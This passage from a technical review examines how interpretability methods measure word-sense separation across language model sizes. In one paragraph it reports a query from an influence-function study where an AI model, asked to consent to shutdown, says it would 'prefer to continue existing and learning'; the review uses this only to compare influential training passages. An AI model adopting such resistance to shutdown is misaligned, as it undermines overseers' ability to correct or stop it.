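Other methods have come closer to the same-token test. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) divides a model's score for a candidate next token into contributions from sparse features, so it examines prediction, as susceptibilities do. In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score for "bug" draws more on insect-related features in one context and on software-related features in another. In three models, eight features per sense predicted a word's sense in new contexts better than a control with shuffled labels did. This is evidence about dictionary senses, which the susceptibility clusters barely cover. But the study tests each model only on words that are single tokens in its own vocabulary, so the models' results may cover different words and are a poor guide to the effect of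 size.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compared activation vectors for the same word in two contexts, in GPT-2, a Llama model and a Qwen model. The distance between the vectors grew through the early and middle layers, then shrank somewhat in the late layers. Swapping the late-layer activations between the two contexts still changed the predicted tokens accordingly, so distance alone can understate a distinction that the model uses. The three models come from different families, so comparing them shows little about the effect of size.

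*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) examined the activations of BERT models and found that larger ones used a greater share of their representation space for the combination of a token with its neighbours, and a smaller share for the token alone. If susceptibility vectors changed in the same way, token identity would be a less likely explanation for the low conductance in larger models. But neighbouring tokens are only a rough stand-in for senses, because "the bank" and "a bank" count as different combinations just as "river bank" and "savings bank" do, even when "bank" has the same sense in both.

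## What do influence functions add about meaning and model size?

A susceptibility vector describes a token by the parts of the network that respond to it, whereas influence functions relate the token to other text. They estimate how the loss on one piece of text would change if another piece had more weight in the training data. Researchers have applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, about 37 times the size of the largest Pythia model for which they have computed susceptibility vectors for single tokens.

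### Two gradients and an inverse Hessian

Suppose a training example i gets slightly more weight. The trained network's weights shift a little, and so does the loss on another example j, called the query. The classical influence function is the rate of that last change:

IF(i, j) = −g_jᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

Here g_i and g_j are the gradients of the two losses at the trained weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Counting example i more heavily in training pushes the model's weights along −g_i. Multiplying this push by the inverse Hessian gives the resulting movement of the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying that movement by g_j gives the change in the loss on the query j. A negative value means that more of i would lower that loss.

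The formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, with the loss rising in every direction around it. But many changes to a neural network's weights leave the loss the same, so some curvatures are zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum.

Directions that are only nearly flat also cause problems. Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 0.01 along the second. If g_i is (2, 1) and g_j is (2, −0.1), the influence is −(4/4 − 0.1/0.01) = +9. The second weight contributes +10 and the first contributes −1, although the query's loss barely depends on the second weight.

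The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to every curvature. With a constant of 1, the influence becomes −(4/5 − 0.1/1.01), or about −0.70, so an example that seemed harmful now seems helpful. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, interpret the damped influence as the response of a network that must stay close to its trained weights and predictions. They expect damped influence to miss larger changes, such as the formation of complex circuits.

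### A covariance between two losses

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They ask how the average loss on j would change over the localized posterior, which susceptibilities also use. The derivation is the one for susceptibilities with the loss on j as the observable, and it gives

BIF(i, j) = −Cov[ℓ_i, ℓ_j].

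Estimating this Bayesian influence function involves drawing weight settings with SGLD, recording both losses at every draw and calculating their covariance. Flat directions no longer make the formula undefined. If the posterior were Gaussian, the leading term would be the damped classical influence, with the localization strength γ as the damping constant. The Bayesian version therefore still depends on the choice of γ, which is much like the choice in the two-weight example.

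For single tokens, Kreer and colleagues divide the covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses. This gives a correlation between −1 and 1 and prevents tokens whose losses vary widely from dominating. A positive correlation corresponds to a helpful influence.

Correlating one token occurrence with many reference tokens, each in its own context, gives an attribution vector:

a_i = (corr[ℓ_i, ℓ_1], corr[ℓ_i, ℓ_2], …, corr[ℓ_i, ℓ_M]).

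Invented numbers show how such a vector could separate two senses of "bank".

| Occurrence | Correlation with "shore" | Correlation with "loan" | Correlation with a comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" in an article about fishing | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| "bank" in an article about mortgages | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The vector's entries correspond to the losses of other tokens instead of the network's components, so it no longer shows which heads are involved. But it makes models easier to compare. All the Pythia models use the same tokenizer, so a researcher could use the same reference tokens for every size. Each entry would then refer to the same token in the same context in every model. The entries of susceptibility vectors from different models don't correspond in this way.

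A longer list of reference tokens doesn't always add information, because every correlation comes from the losses at the same draws. With 400 draws, the vectors can vary in at most 399 independent directions, even if each has 10,000 entries. The sampling noise that may blur the clusters in larger models could also blur these vectors.

### Words that share a meaning in Pythia-2.8B

Kreer and colleagues calculated correlations between tokens in passages from the Pile, using Pythia-2.8B. They ran five chains of 1,000 draws each and varied only the attention weights. The correlations were highest for translations, alternate spellings and synonyms. For example, "she" correlated with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives". In other examples, the most strongly correlated tokens served similar purposes, such as naming countries or giving years.

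These pairs are different tokens with the same meaning, whereas sense separation involves one token with several meanings. A model could link tokens that share a meaning without separating the senses of any one token. If "bank" correlated with both "lender" and "shore" in every context, it would have the right neighbours for both senses without the model separating them. Separating them requires the correlations to change with context.

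The examples also don't establish that dictionary meaning links the tokens. "3" and "three" both appear where a number is needed, and "She" and "elle" can both open a sentence about a woman already mentioned. A network could respond similarly to such tokens because they have similar uses. Kreer and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate the method and don't report what share of the strongest correlations are translations or synonyms. They also show examples from Pythia-14M but give no score for either model, so the examples can't show whether the larger one groups meanings better.

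Kreer and colleagues don't report a result for one token in two senses. Neither does *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which measures influence between classes of token, such as opening and closing brackets. It leaves pairs of the same token out of its averages because they could have spuriously high covariances. That is sensible for comparing classes, but those pairs would matter most for comparing senses. A test of "bank" would compare the correlation between two riverside occurrences with the correlation between a riverside occurrence and a financial one. Any increase from sharing a token would affect both correlations, so a difference between them would still be informative.

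Lee and colleagues ran a test that researchers could adapt. For each token in a sample, they found the 30 other tokens with the most influence on it in Pythia-14M and used their classes to predict its class, correcting for how common each class was. By the end of training, the predictions beat chance for every class. The classes included word endings and both kinds of bracket, so the result concerns functional uses, and it again mostly addresses whether different tokens with the same role are grouped together.

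### How well the Bayesian version predicts retraining

The standard approximation to the classical formula in large models is eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's curvature using two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and the other for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature along the directions that these matrices define.

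Kreer and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with EK-FAC by retraining a small image classifier 100 times on random subsets of its data and checking how well each method predicted the resulting losses. The two methods scored about the same, with the Bayesian one slightly ahead on small datasets and EK-FAC slightly ahead on large ones. But the scores varied a good deal when the researchers repeated the experiment with new random seeds. They concede that the score may be unreliable, or that influence functions in general may not capture the real effect of single examples.

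In the retraining test on fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. So their claim of state-of-the-art accuracy is based on their tests with images.

The token pairs in Pythia-2.8B have not been checked this way. Retraining a model of that size many times would take too much compute, and EK-FAC normally measures the effect of a training token on a whole query rather than on each token in it. A simple implementation would need far too much memory to produce a full table of token-to-token influences. The Bayesian method gets the whole table from the same draws. It was also about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested, for a small job with 400 training passages and 18 queries. EK-FAC becomes more efficient with many queries because it fits its curvature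 matrices only once.

### From shared words to shared themes, 810 million to 52 billion parameters

The best-known evidence about influence and model size comes from an older study, in which Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the training passages that most influenced a given response, in models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one query, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it answers that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning".

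In the 810-million-parameter model, all 20 of the most influential passages shared short runs of tokens with the query but were on subjects with little or no connection to it. One described Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another argued that an Israeli government had no right to "continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few tokens with the query but had a related theme. In the first, from a science-fiction novel, a computer called Hal pleaded with its crew to stay. The second described a man close to death in a desert.

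This example is closer to a same-token comparison than the Pythia-2.8B examples are. In the smaller model, a passage about churches that contained "existing" strongly influenced a response in which a machine's plea used the same word. In the larger model, such matches were no longer among the most influential. The example doesn't clearly show two senses, though, because "existing" means much the same thing in both texts.

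The ranking could also change for two reasons. The larger model might respond less to shared words, which would suggest that it separates their uses better. Or it might respond to shared words as much as the smaller model does but more strongly to shared themes, which would push the word matches down the list. The ranking alone doesn't show which of these happened. It would be more informative to compare the influence of the same church passage in both models, measured as a fraction of a typical strong influence in each.

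Grosse and colleagues report that larger models also tend to generalize more abstractly in programming, mathematical reasoning, role-playing and text in different languages. The result on languages fits the pairing of "She" and "elle" in Pythia-2.8B, though Kreer and colleagues didn't test whether such pairings strengthen with size.

Paraphrase isn't on that list, and another result suggests that even the largest model's abstraction depended on the order of phrases. A training passage had almost no influence unless the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the response. "Paris is the capital of France" would therefore do little to help a model complete "The capital of France is", although the two sentences state the same fact.

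Kreer and colleagues partly confirmed this pattern for smaller models. They used another of Grosse and colleagues' queries, in which an assistant describes its objective, and searched 400 passages from the Pile for influential ones. In Pythia-2.8B, neither EK-FAC nor the Bayesian method found passages obviously related to the response. With the Bayesian method, much of the influence came from shared tokens, including full stops and "to". "Service" in a passage also correlated with "services" and "serving" in the response.

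The same model therefore looks much more sensitive to meaning when the influence covers single tokens than when it covers whole passages. Adding up the pairs of tokens, one from the response and one from the passage, can produce this difference by itself. Suppose the response and the passage each contain five full stops, and the response also contains a word whose synonym appears in the passage. The full stops make 25 pairs and the synonyms only one, so if every pair had the same covariance, the full stops would contribute 25 times as much. The 810-million-parameter model might therefore also have linked words by meaning without this showing in its passage rankings.

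The two studies also cover different weights. Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only through the feed-forward networks, while Kreer and colleagues got their main token results by varying only the attention weights. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), leaving out the attention weights lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 in a very small language model. The paper treats this loss of accuracy as acceptable for large models, but it may be less acceptable for token senses, since attention brings in the surrounding text. Nobody appears to have measured the loss for that purpose. Either way, the 2.8-billion-parameter result shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as the results at 810 million and 52 billion.

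### Influence that peaks or changes sign during training

Each of these comparisons uses one checkpoint per model, meaning the weights saved at one point in training. Lee and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because the influence between two examples can rise, fall or change sign during training.

Their argument treats learning as a move between two arrangements of the weights, an old one and a new one. If the posterior gives the new arrangement a probability of π, then

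Cov[ℓ_i, ℓ_j] = average covariance within the arrangements + π(1 − π) Δ_i Δ_j,

where Δ_i is the difference in the average loss on i between the new arrangement and the old one. The factor π(1 − π) is largest, at 0.25, when the two are equally likely, and it nearly vanishes before and after the change.

Suppose the covariance between two examples' losses is 0.01 within each arrangement, and the new arrangement lowers both losses by 0.4. Halfway through the change, the total covariance is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.05, five times the value within each arrangement. If the new arrangement instead lowers one loss by 0.4 and raises the other by 0.4, the total is −0.03. The two examples then appear to harm each other, although they help each other slightly within both arrangements.

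Lee and colleagues first tested the idea on a tiny network that learned facts about eight living things. Early on, while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" improved its predictions for "sparrow". Later, while it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made those predictions worse. Retraining the network without "dog" gave a similar pattern.

They then followed token classes through the training of Pythia-14M. Delimiters such as opening and closing brackets helped each other very early, but the relationship soon reversed as the model learned to distinguish them. The influence among tokens that the model can predict by copying grew from around step 128 until about step 30,000, then declined.

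An intervention in a 3-million-parameter model suggests that these changes in influence matter for learning. Lee and colleagues gave copyable tokens four times their usual weight for 500 steps at various points in training. Starting this at step 4,000 or 5,000, when the tokens' influence on one another was growing quickly, made the copying heads form sooner. Starting it near the beginning of training delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly.

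If uses of a single token behave like "dog" and "sparrow", the sign of their influence on each other could show when a model separates them. Training on asterisks for multiplication might help the model with asterisks for emphasis while it treats them alike, and vice versa, then interfere while it learns the difference. However, Lee and colleagues excluded same-token pairs from the averages, so they did not test this idea. Their language models had at most 14 million parameters, so they did not test the effect of size either.

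The changes over time still complicate comparisons between model sizes. At the last checkpoint, every Pythia model has seen the same amount of text, but a small model might only just be learning a distinction that a large one learned long before. The small model could then show the stronger influence between the two uses, and comparing the models at that checkpoint would put them in the wrong order. Susceptibilities are also covariances, so they have the same problem.

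The problem may be modest for copying. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which Pythia models began to learn copying at about the same point in training. But copying helps with almost any text, and different models might learn a rare sense of "bank" at very different times. The Pythia project released checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers could plot the correlation between two uses for each model size and compare when it peaks or changes sign.

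The sampling settings would have to stay the same across those curves. Kreer and colleagues found that images of oranges helped an image classifier with a picture of a lemon according to the Bayesian method, but hurt it according to EK-FAC. They suggest the Bayesian settings may have been too coarse, so the method captured the shared category of fruit rather than the difference between oranges and lemons. Changing nβ between model sizes could similarly hide or reveal the difference between two uses of a token.

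## What do activations and sparse features show across model sizes?

Computing an activation vector takes a single pass through the network, without gradients or repeated sampling. So researchers have been able to compare word senses in models of up to 70 billion parameters, 50 times the size of the largest Pythia model with published susceptibility clusters. The activation evidence concerns how models represent a token they have read, not how they predict it.

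### Similarity within a sense and between senses

The most common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A researcher collects occurrences of a word and averages the similarity between their activation vectors over pairs with the same sense, then over pairs with different senses. If the first average is higher, the model separates the senses to some degree.

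Suppose two riverside occurrences of "bank" have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, 2), and two financial ones have (10, −1) and (10, −2). The average cosine similarity is 0.995 within a sense and 0.954 between senses, so the senses look almost identical. But the first entry is 10 in all four vectors, so it doesn't help distinguish the senses. If we subtract the average vector, (10, 0), from each, the similarity becomes 1 within a sense and −1 between senses.

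Raw similarities are also hard to compare across real models. *Lost in Context?* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) compared seven older models. In GPT-2's last layer, occurrences of a word in the same sense had an average similarity of 0.99, while randomly chosen words averaged 0.97. In BERT, the averages were 0.67 and 0.47. A similarity of 0.95 is therefore well above the same-sense average in BERT but below the average for random words in GPT-2.

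A linear probe avoids this problem. It is a classifier that multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight and predicts the sense from the sum. In the "bank" example, it would put all its weight on the second entry and make no mistakes. But if a vector has more entries than the training set has examples, a probe can usually fit even random labels, so its accuracy should be measured only on new occurrences. Larger models also have vectors with more entries, which may give their probes an advantage.

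Clustering needs no sense labels, but the researcher has to decide how close two vectors must be to share a cluster. With a cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) of 0.3 as the threshold, all four vectors for "bank" fall in one cluster, since no two are more than 0.08 apart. If the researcher first subtracts the average vector from each, the same threshold gives two clusters.

### An early comparison of two sizes

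Haber and Poesio compared BERT's two main sizes on the same short sentences. BERT reads text in both directions, so it can use a clue that comes after the word. The next table gives their average similarities in the last layer, and the ratio of the distance between senses to the distance within a sense, calculated from those averages.

| | BERT Base | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|
| Words with unrelated meanings: same meaning | 0.93 | 0.85 |
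| Words with unrelated meanings: different meanings | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Ratio of distances | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Words with related senses: same sense | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Words with related senses: different senses | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Ratio of distances | 1.3 | 1.3 |

For unrelated meanings, the gap in similarity grew from 0.15 in the smaller model to 0.41 in the larger one, but the larger model's vectors were also further apart when the meaning was the same. Relative to that spread, separation improved modestly for unrelated meanings and not at all for related senses. Summing the last four layers instead of using only the last one gives nearly the same results.

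### The choice of layer

A model has a different vector for the same word at every layer, and the layer that separates senses best is often not the last. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* measured this separation in three models, using words with unrelated meanings and words such as "mouse" that gained a related technical sense. The table shows the paper's cosine distances between a word's vectors in two contexts, for words with unrelated meanings. The GPT-2 figures are means and the others are medians.

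| Model | Parameters | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The 3-billion-parameter model has a larger distance than the 32-billion-parameter model in the late layers and a smaller one in the middle layers. Comparing the models at a single layer could therefore suggest either that distance increases with size or that it decreases.

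The distances also have no baseline for words that keep the same sense. The closest is a control in Llama that compares a word across two sentences in which its role is reversed, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle layers was 0.22, well below 0.55. But the control sentences contain the same words, whereas the two sentences for an ambiguous word usually have little in common, so that word's distance might be large even if its sense stayed the same.

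Some of the sentences also put the clue after the ambiguous word. One pair starts with "The bank of the river" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". These models process text from left to right, so they have not processed "river" or "deposit" when they reach "bank". Any difference between the two vectors must come from the preceding words, which reveal little about the sense.

Comparing models by their best layer would tend to favor models with more layers. Qwen has 64 layers and GPT-2 Small has 12, so even if all the layers were equally good, the highest of Qwen's 64 noisy scores would tend to exceed the highest of GPT-2 Small's 12. Choosing each model's layer on one half of the words and scoring it on the other half would remove that advantage.

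### Labels from the subject of a document

Most studies need someone to label the sense of every occurrence, which limits how many words they can cover. The toolkit for contextual individuation (September 2026) instead uses the document's subject area as the label. Its manual uses the term "bridge form" for a word that recurs across subjects with different senses, such as "current", which can refer to electricity in physics, a type of account in economics and a movement of water in physical geography. The researcher chooses narrow Wikipedia categories in advance, and the software collects the word's occurrences and measures their separation at every layer.

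The toolkit compares two subjects at a time because, with more than two, the silhouette coefficient compares an occurrence's own group only with the nearest other group. Suppose an occurrence of "current" in a physics article is at an average distance of 1 from other physics occurrences, 1.2 from geography ones and 5 from economics ones. Its silhouette is (1.2 − 1)/1.2, or 0.17, with all three groups pooled, but (5 − 1)/5, or 0.8, against economics alone. The pooled score would hide the clear separation between electric currents and current accounts.

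The manual describes the method but reports no results for any model. The same code works on models of any size, so a study of the whole Pythia family would be straightforward. It would still need a control for topic, such as the word "Thursday", which has the same sense in physics and economics articles.

### Shared words and shared meanings, 110 million to 70 billion parameters

The widest range of sizes comes from Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, who studied 407 nouns and verbs in nine models. They took sentences with human sense labels and compared the activations inside the feed-forward networks for four kinds of pair:

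- the same word with the same meaning;
- the same word with different meanings;
- different words with the same meaning, such as synonyms;
- different words with different meanings.

In all nine models, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. Even in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the average similarity was higher for a shared word (0.117) than for a shared meaning (0.076).

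Ait Hou and Hwa summarize the difference as a ratio,

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning).

A positive R means that sharing a word adds more similarity than sharing a meaning, and R is 1 if sharing a word accounts for all of the similarity.

R doesn't directly measure how well a model separates the senses of one word, but under one assumption we can work that out. Suppose sharing a word always adds w to the similarity, and sharing a meaning always adds m. Then R = (w − m)/(w + m), and the contribution of meaning as a share of the total is

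m/(w + m) = (1 − R)/2.

Here m is also the difference between same-sense and different-sense pairs of the same word, the separation we want. The next table applies this to the models with published figures for individual layers, except the two that read in both directions.

| Model | Parameters | R in the first layer | Lowest R in any layer | Share due to meaning at the lowest R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
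| GPT-2 | 117 million | 0.74 | 0.29 | 36% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 0.75 | 0.27 | 37% |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.29 | 36% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 13 billion | 0.91 | 0.25 | 38% |

The best layers of these models score almost the same, although the largest model has over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Ait Hou and Hwa give an average R of 0.45 across the layers of the 70-billion-parameter model. The average for GPT-2, calculated from its twelve layers, is 0.48. Model size has no clear effect on this measure.

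The assumption behind the last column may hold less well in the largest models. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the contributions of word and meaning are additive to within 0.04 in every model. But similarities in the 70-billion-parameter model span only about 0.09, so an error of 0.04 would matter more there than in a model with a wider range. The study also used only words with clearly different senses, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of model size on finer distinctions.

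Another of their experiments does show a difference between small and large models. Ait Hou and Hwa chose neurons that respond very differently to two senses of a word and replaced each neuron's activity with its average. In models of up to 345 million parameters, this changed the predictions three to five times as much as doing the same to other neurons. At 12 and 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. Larger models may spread the distinction over more neurons, but one would expect a weaker effect anyway, because the experiment altered about 50 neurons per layer at every size, which is 1.6 per cent of a layer in GPT-2 and 0.24 per cent in Pythia-12B.

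Ait Hou and Hwa call neurons "sense-blind" if they respond about equally to both senses, but a group of these neurons can still carry information about the sense. On a separate set of 20 words, a classifier identified the sense with 83.6 per cent accuracy using only the least selective neurons in GPT-2, and 89.8 per cent using only the most selective. For Pythia-1B, which is over eight times larger, the figures were 84.6 and 89.3 per cent, so the larger model again did no better overall.

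### Martin's law during training

In human language, more frequent words tend to have more senses, a pattern known as Martin's law. Kugler (2025), in *Emergent Lexical Semantics in Neural Language Models*, tested whether this pattern holds in text generated by four Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model generated 100 passages of 512 tokens at each of 30 checkpoints. Kugler clustered the last-layer vectors of each word that occurred at least five times and counted each cluster as a sense. The clustering method, DBSCAN, linked occurrences within a cosine distance of 0.3, and two linked occurrences were enough to form a cluster.

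The correlation between a word's frequency and its number of clusters was near zero at first, started to rise around step 100, and exceeded 0.6 in all four models at about step 10,000. By around step 100,000, it had dropped to about 0.5 in the two larger models and almost to zero in the two smaller ones. Kugler concludes that models below roughly 200 million parameters can't maintain several senses per word as training continues.

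The decline might instead come from the fixed distance of 0.3. If a model's last-layer vectors all became more alike late in training, as in the example with the shared first entry, DBSCAN would join every occurrence of a word into one cluster even if the senses remained distinct. Kugler argues that the clusters don't simply merge and that the small models write text in which words lack variety, but reports no test that distinguishes the two explanations. Merging fits another result quite well, because some structure survived after the clusters had gone: frequent words' vectors varied more than rare words' throughout most of training, even in the small models.

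Even the rise may partly reflect how often words occur. A word with five occurrences can have at most two clusters, while a word with 200 can have up to 100, so frequent words have more chances to form clusters regardless of how many senses they have. Sampling five random occurrences of every word would remove this advantage.

The models also wrote different texts, so a difference between two sizes could come from what they wrote or from how they represented it. Running all four models on the same human text would separate these two explanations, and Kugler recommends a comparison with human text. The published figures for the small models at late checkpoints also conflict. One passage reports no words with several clusters, and another reports between 200 and 250.

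### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for more meaningful directions in activation space. A sparse autoencoder searches for them by dictionary learning, the method that Gordon and colleagues suggest for susceptibility vectors. It writes each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ x₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here x₀ is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction (a sparse feature) and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. An encoder computes the activities from x, and a decoder adds the directions up again. Training minimizes

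‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x),

where x̂ is the reconstructed vector and the second term keeps most features at zero.

Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, so riverside and financial uses of "bank" activate different features. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this with existing autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Depending on the model and layer, 18 to 36 per cent of the features that were often active on an ambiguous word responded about equally to both senses. The researchers describe these features as blending the senses.

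The autoencoder may still have separated the senses in those 18 to 36 per cent of cases. In layer 8 of GPT-2, for example, an ambiguous word activated about 19 features on average, and fewer than three responded equally to both senses. A word could have one feature for its spelling and several others for its sense, which would be enough to tell the senses apart. The percentages also don't show an effect of size, because they come from only two models, with 117 million and 410 million parameters, whose autoencoders also differ in size.

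One GPT-2 feature responded equally to both senses of 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "cell". Ait Hou and Hwa take this as a sign that it encodes the form of a word. But the feature was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it can hardly identify the form of any particular word, and its equal responses may simply reflect how often it is active.

### What it means for a cluster to match a feature

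Gordon and colleagues checked their susceptibility clusters against sparse features. No autoencoder was available for Pythia-14M, so they compared its 510 clusters with features from three middle layers of Pythia-70M. They found matches for 259 of the clusters (50.8 per cent).

To test whether a feature matched a cluster, Gordon and colleagues took up to 30 of the cluster's occurrences and a window of about 60 tokens around each. The feature counted as unusually active if its activity at the token was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its values in that window. It matched the cluster if it was unusually active in at least 80 per cent of the occurrences. As a baseline, they measured how often the feature was unusually active on occurrences from 20 other randomly chosen clusters. For almost all the matches, the baseline was below 5 per cent.

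One matched cluster contains the opening brackets after function names in mathematics exercises. Its feature was unusually active on 93.3 per cent of the sampled brackets, compared with a baseline of 4.3 per cent. However, a feature that responded to every opening bracket would pass this test just as easily. Pythia-14M has at least four other clusters of opening brackets, but a random sample of 20 of the 509 other clusters would miss all four about 85 per cent of the time. The baseline would therefore usually be near zero even if the feature did not distinguish between uses. To show that the two methods agree about the uses of a bracket, one would have to test the feature on the brackets before multiple-choice options.

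The autoencoder can agree with the clustering even when no feature matches a cluster. Suppose the cluster of "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject contained the four words in equal numbers, and the autoencoder had a separate feature for each. Each feature would cover 25 per cent of the cluster and none would match, even though the autoencoder made every distinction the clustering did and also separated the four words. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, because several features are normally active on a token while their method puts each token in only one cluster.

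The comparison also pairs predicting a token in Pythia-14M with reading it in Pythia-70M. The 50.8 per cent rate therefore suggests that both methods pick up many of the same patterns in text, but it doesn't measure how much they agree on token senses.

### How dictionary size can look like model size

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) directly tests whether sparse features separate dictionary senses, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, its meanings differ, as when "space" refers to outer space in only one sentence. For each pair, the test checks whether the most active feature on the word is the same in both sentences.

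The two most important scores here are recall, the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. There are equal numbers of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, so the overall accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. An autoencoder that always had the same top feature would have a recall of 1, a specificity of 0 and an accuracy of 50 per cent.

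In GPT-2 Small, accuracy generally rose with dictionary size (the number of features) at first, then levelled off. Specificity was higher in deeper layers, and higher for the output of the attention heads than for that of the feed-forward networks. Minegishi and colleagues infer that attention helps distinguish senses.

Specificity alone can be misleading, though, because any split between features can raise it. Suppose a larger dictionary lowers recall from 0.70 to 0.55 and raises specificity from 0.50 to 0.65. Accuracy stays at 60 per cent, so the larger dictionary makes more distinctions, but they don't match differences in meaning any better than before.

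The F1 score has the opposite bias. It combines recall with the share of same-feature pairs that have the same meaning, and the useless autoencoder would get an F1 of 0.67, higher than either dictionary in this example. Minegishi and colleagues used F1 to rank three autoencoder designs, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that a design separates meanings better.

Dictionary size can distort comparisons between models because researchers often set it as a multiple of the vector's length. Minegishi and colleagues used a multiple of 32, which gives 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small. The same multiple would give 16,384 features for Pythia-70M and 163,840 for Pythia-12B. If the larger model then had more features for "bank", the cause could be the larger dictionary rather than the model. Using the same dictionary size for both models can also distort the comparison. A dictionary of 32,768 features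 has 64 features per vector entry in Pythia-70M but only 6.4 in Pythia-12B, so it might describe the larger model more coarsely. The safest design would be to train dictionaries of several sizes on each model and compare how the results change with dictionary size.

A larger dictionary doesn't always change the result. Ait Hou and Hwa compared dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features for GPT-2. They found that 18 to 32 per cent of active features responded equally to both senses in the smaller dictionary, and 22 to 33 per cent in the larger one. This doesn't conflict with Minegishi and colleagues' result, because their test uses only the most active feature, while Ait Hou and Hwa's measure covers all the features that are often active on a word.

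Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, applied sparse features to all ten sizes of Pythia, though they looked for topics such as physics and law, not token senses. They trained one autoencoder, with 512 features and only one active at a time, on Pythia-12B. To use it on the smaller models, they rotated those models' vectors to match the 12B model's as closely as possible. Fewer than 5 per cent of the topic features became active in models below 200 million parameters, but about 95 per cent did in the 410-million-parameter model.

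A jump that sharp might have a simpler cause than new knowledge. Only the strongest feature can be active on each input, so if a small model's vectors share a large common component, the same few features could be strongest every time and the others would seem to be missing. A common component in the small models' vectors could also explain why Kugler's results divide the Pythia models between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Subtracting each model's average vector and repeating the two analyses would be an easy way to test this.

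### Does a correct answer require separate vectors?

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the right sense of a word in a sentence, usually from a dictionary's list. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* cites Yae and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy on this task improves with the number of parameters. The contextual individuation manual summarizes a study by Basile and colleagues (2025), in which large models did well without special training, but mid-sized models trained for the task were better at choosing among listed senses. It also cites an overview by Navigli (2026), who finds that large language models persistently fail on infrequent senses.

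If a model gives different answers about two sentences that use the same word in different senses, its vectors must differ at the position where it produces the answer. They don't have to differ at the word itself, because the clue to its sense may come later, as in "The match ended without a winner". So larger models can give better answers even if their vectors for the word are no further apart.

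Even at the word itself, a small cosine distance can have a large effect on the next-token prediction. Two vectors of length r with cosine similarity c are r√(2(1 − c)) apart. If r is 30 and c is 0.98, they are 6 apart. A next token whose output vector has length 1 and points along that difference would score 6 points higher in one context than in the other, which multiplies its odds by about 400 if the other scores stay the same.

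There is some evidence that models' judgments of word meaning can differ from what their internal vectors would suggest. According to *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Capone and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate how similar a word's meaning was in two contexts. The ratings agreed moderately well with human ones but correlated only weakly with the similarity of the models' own vectors.

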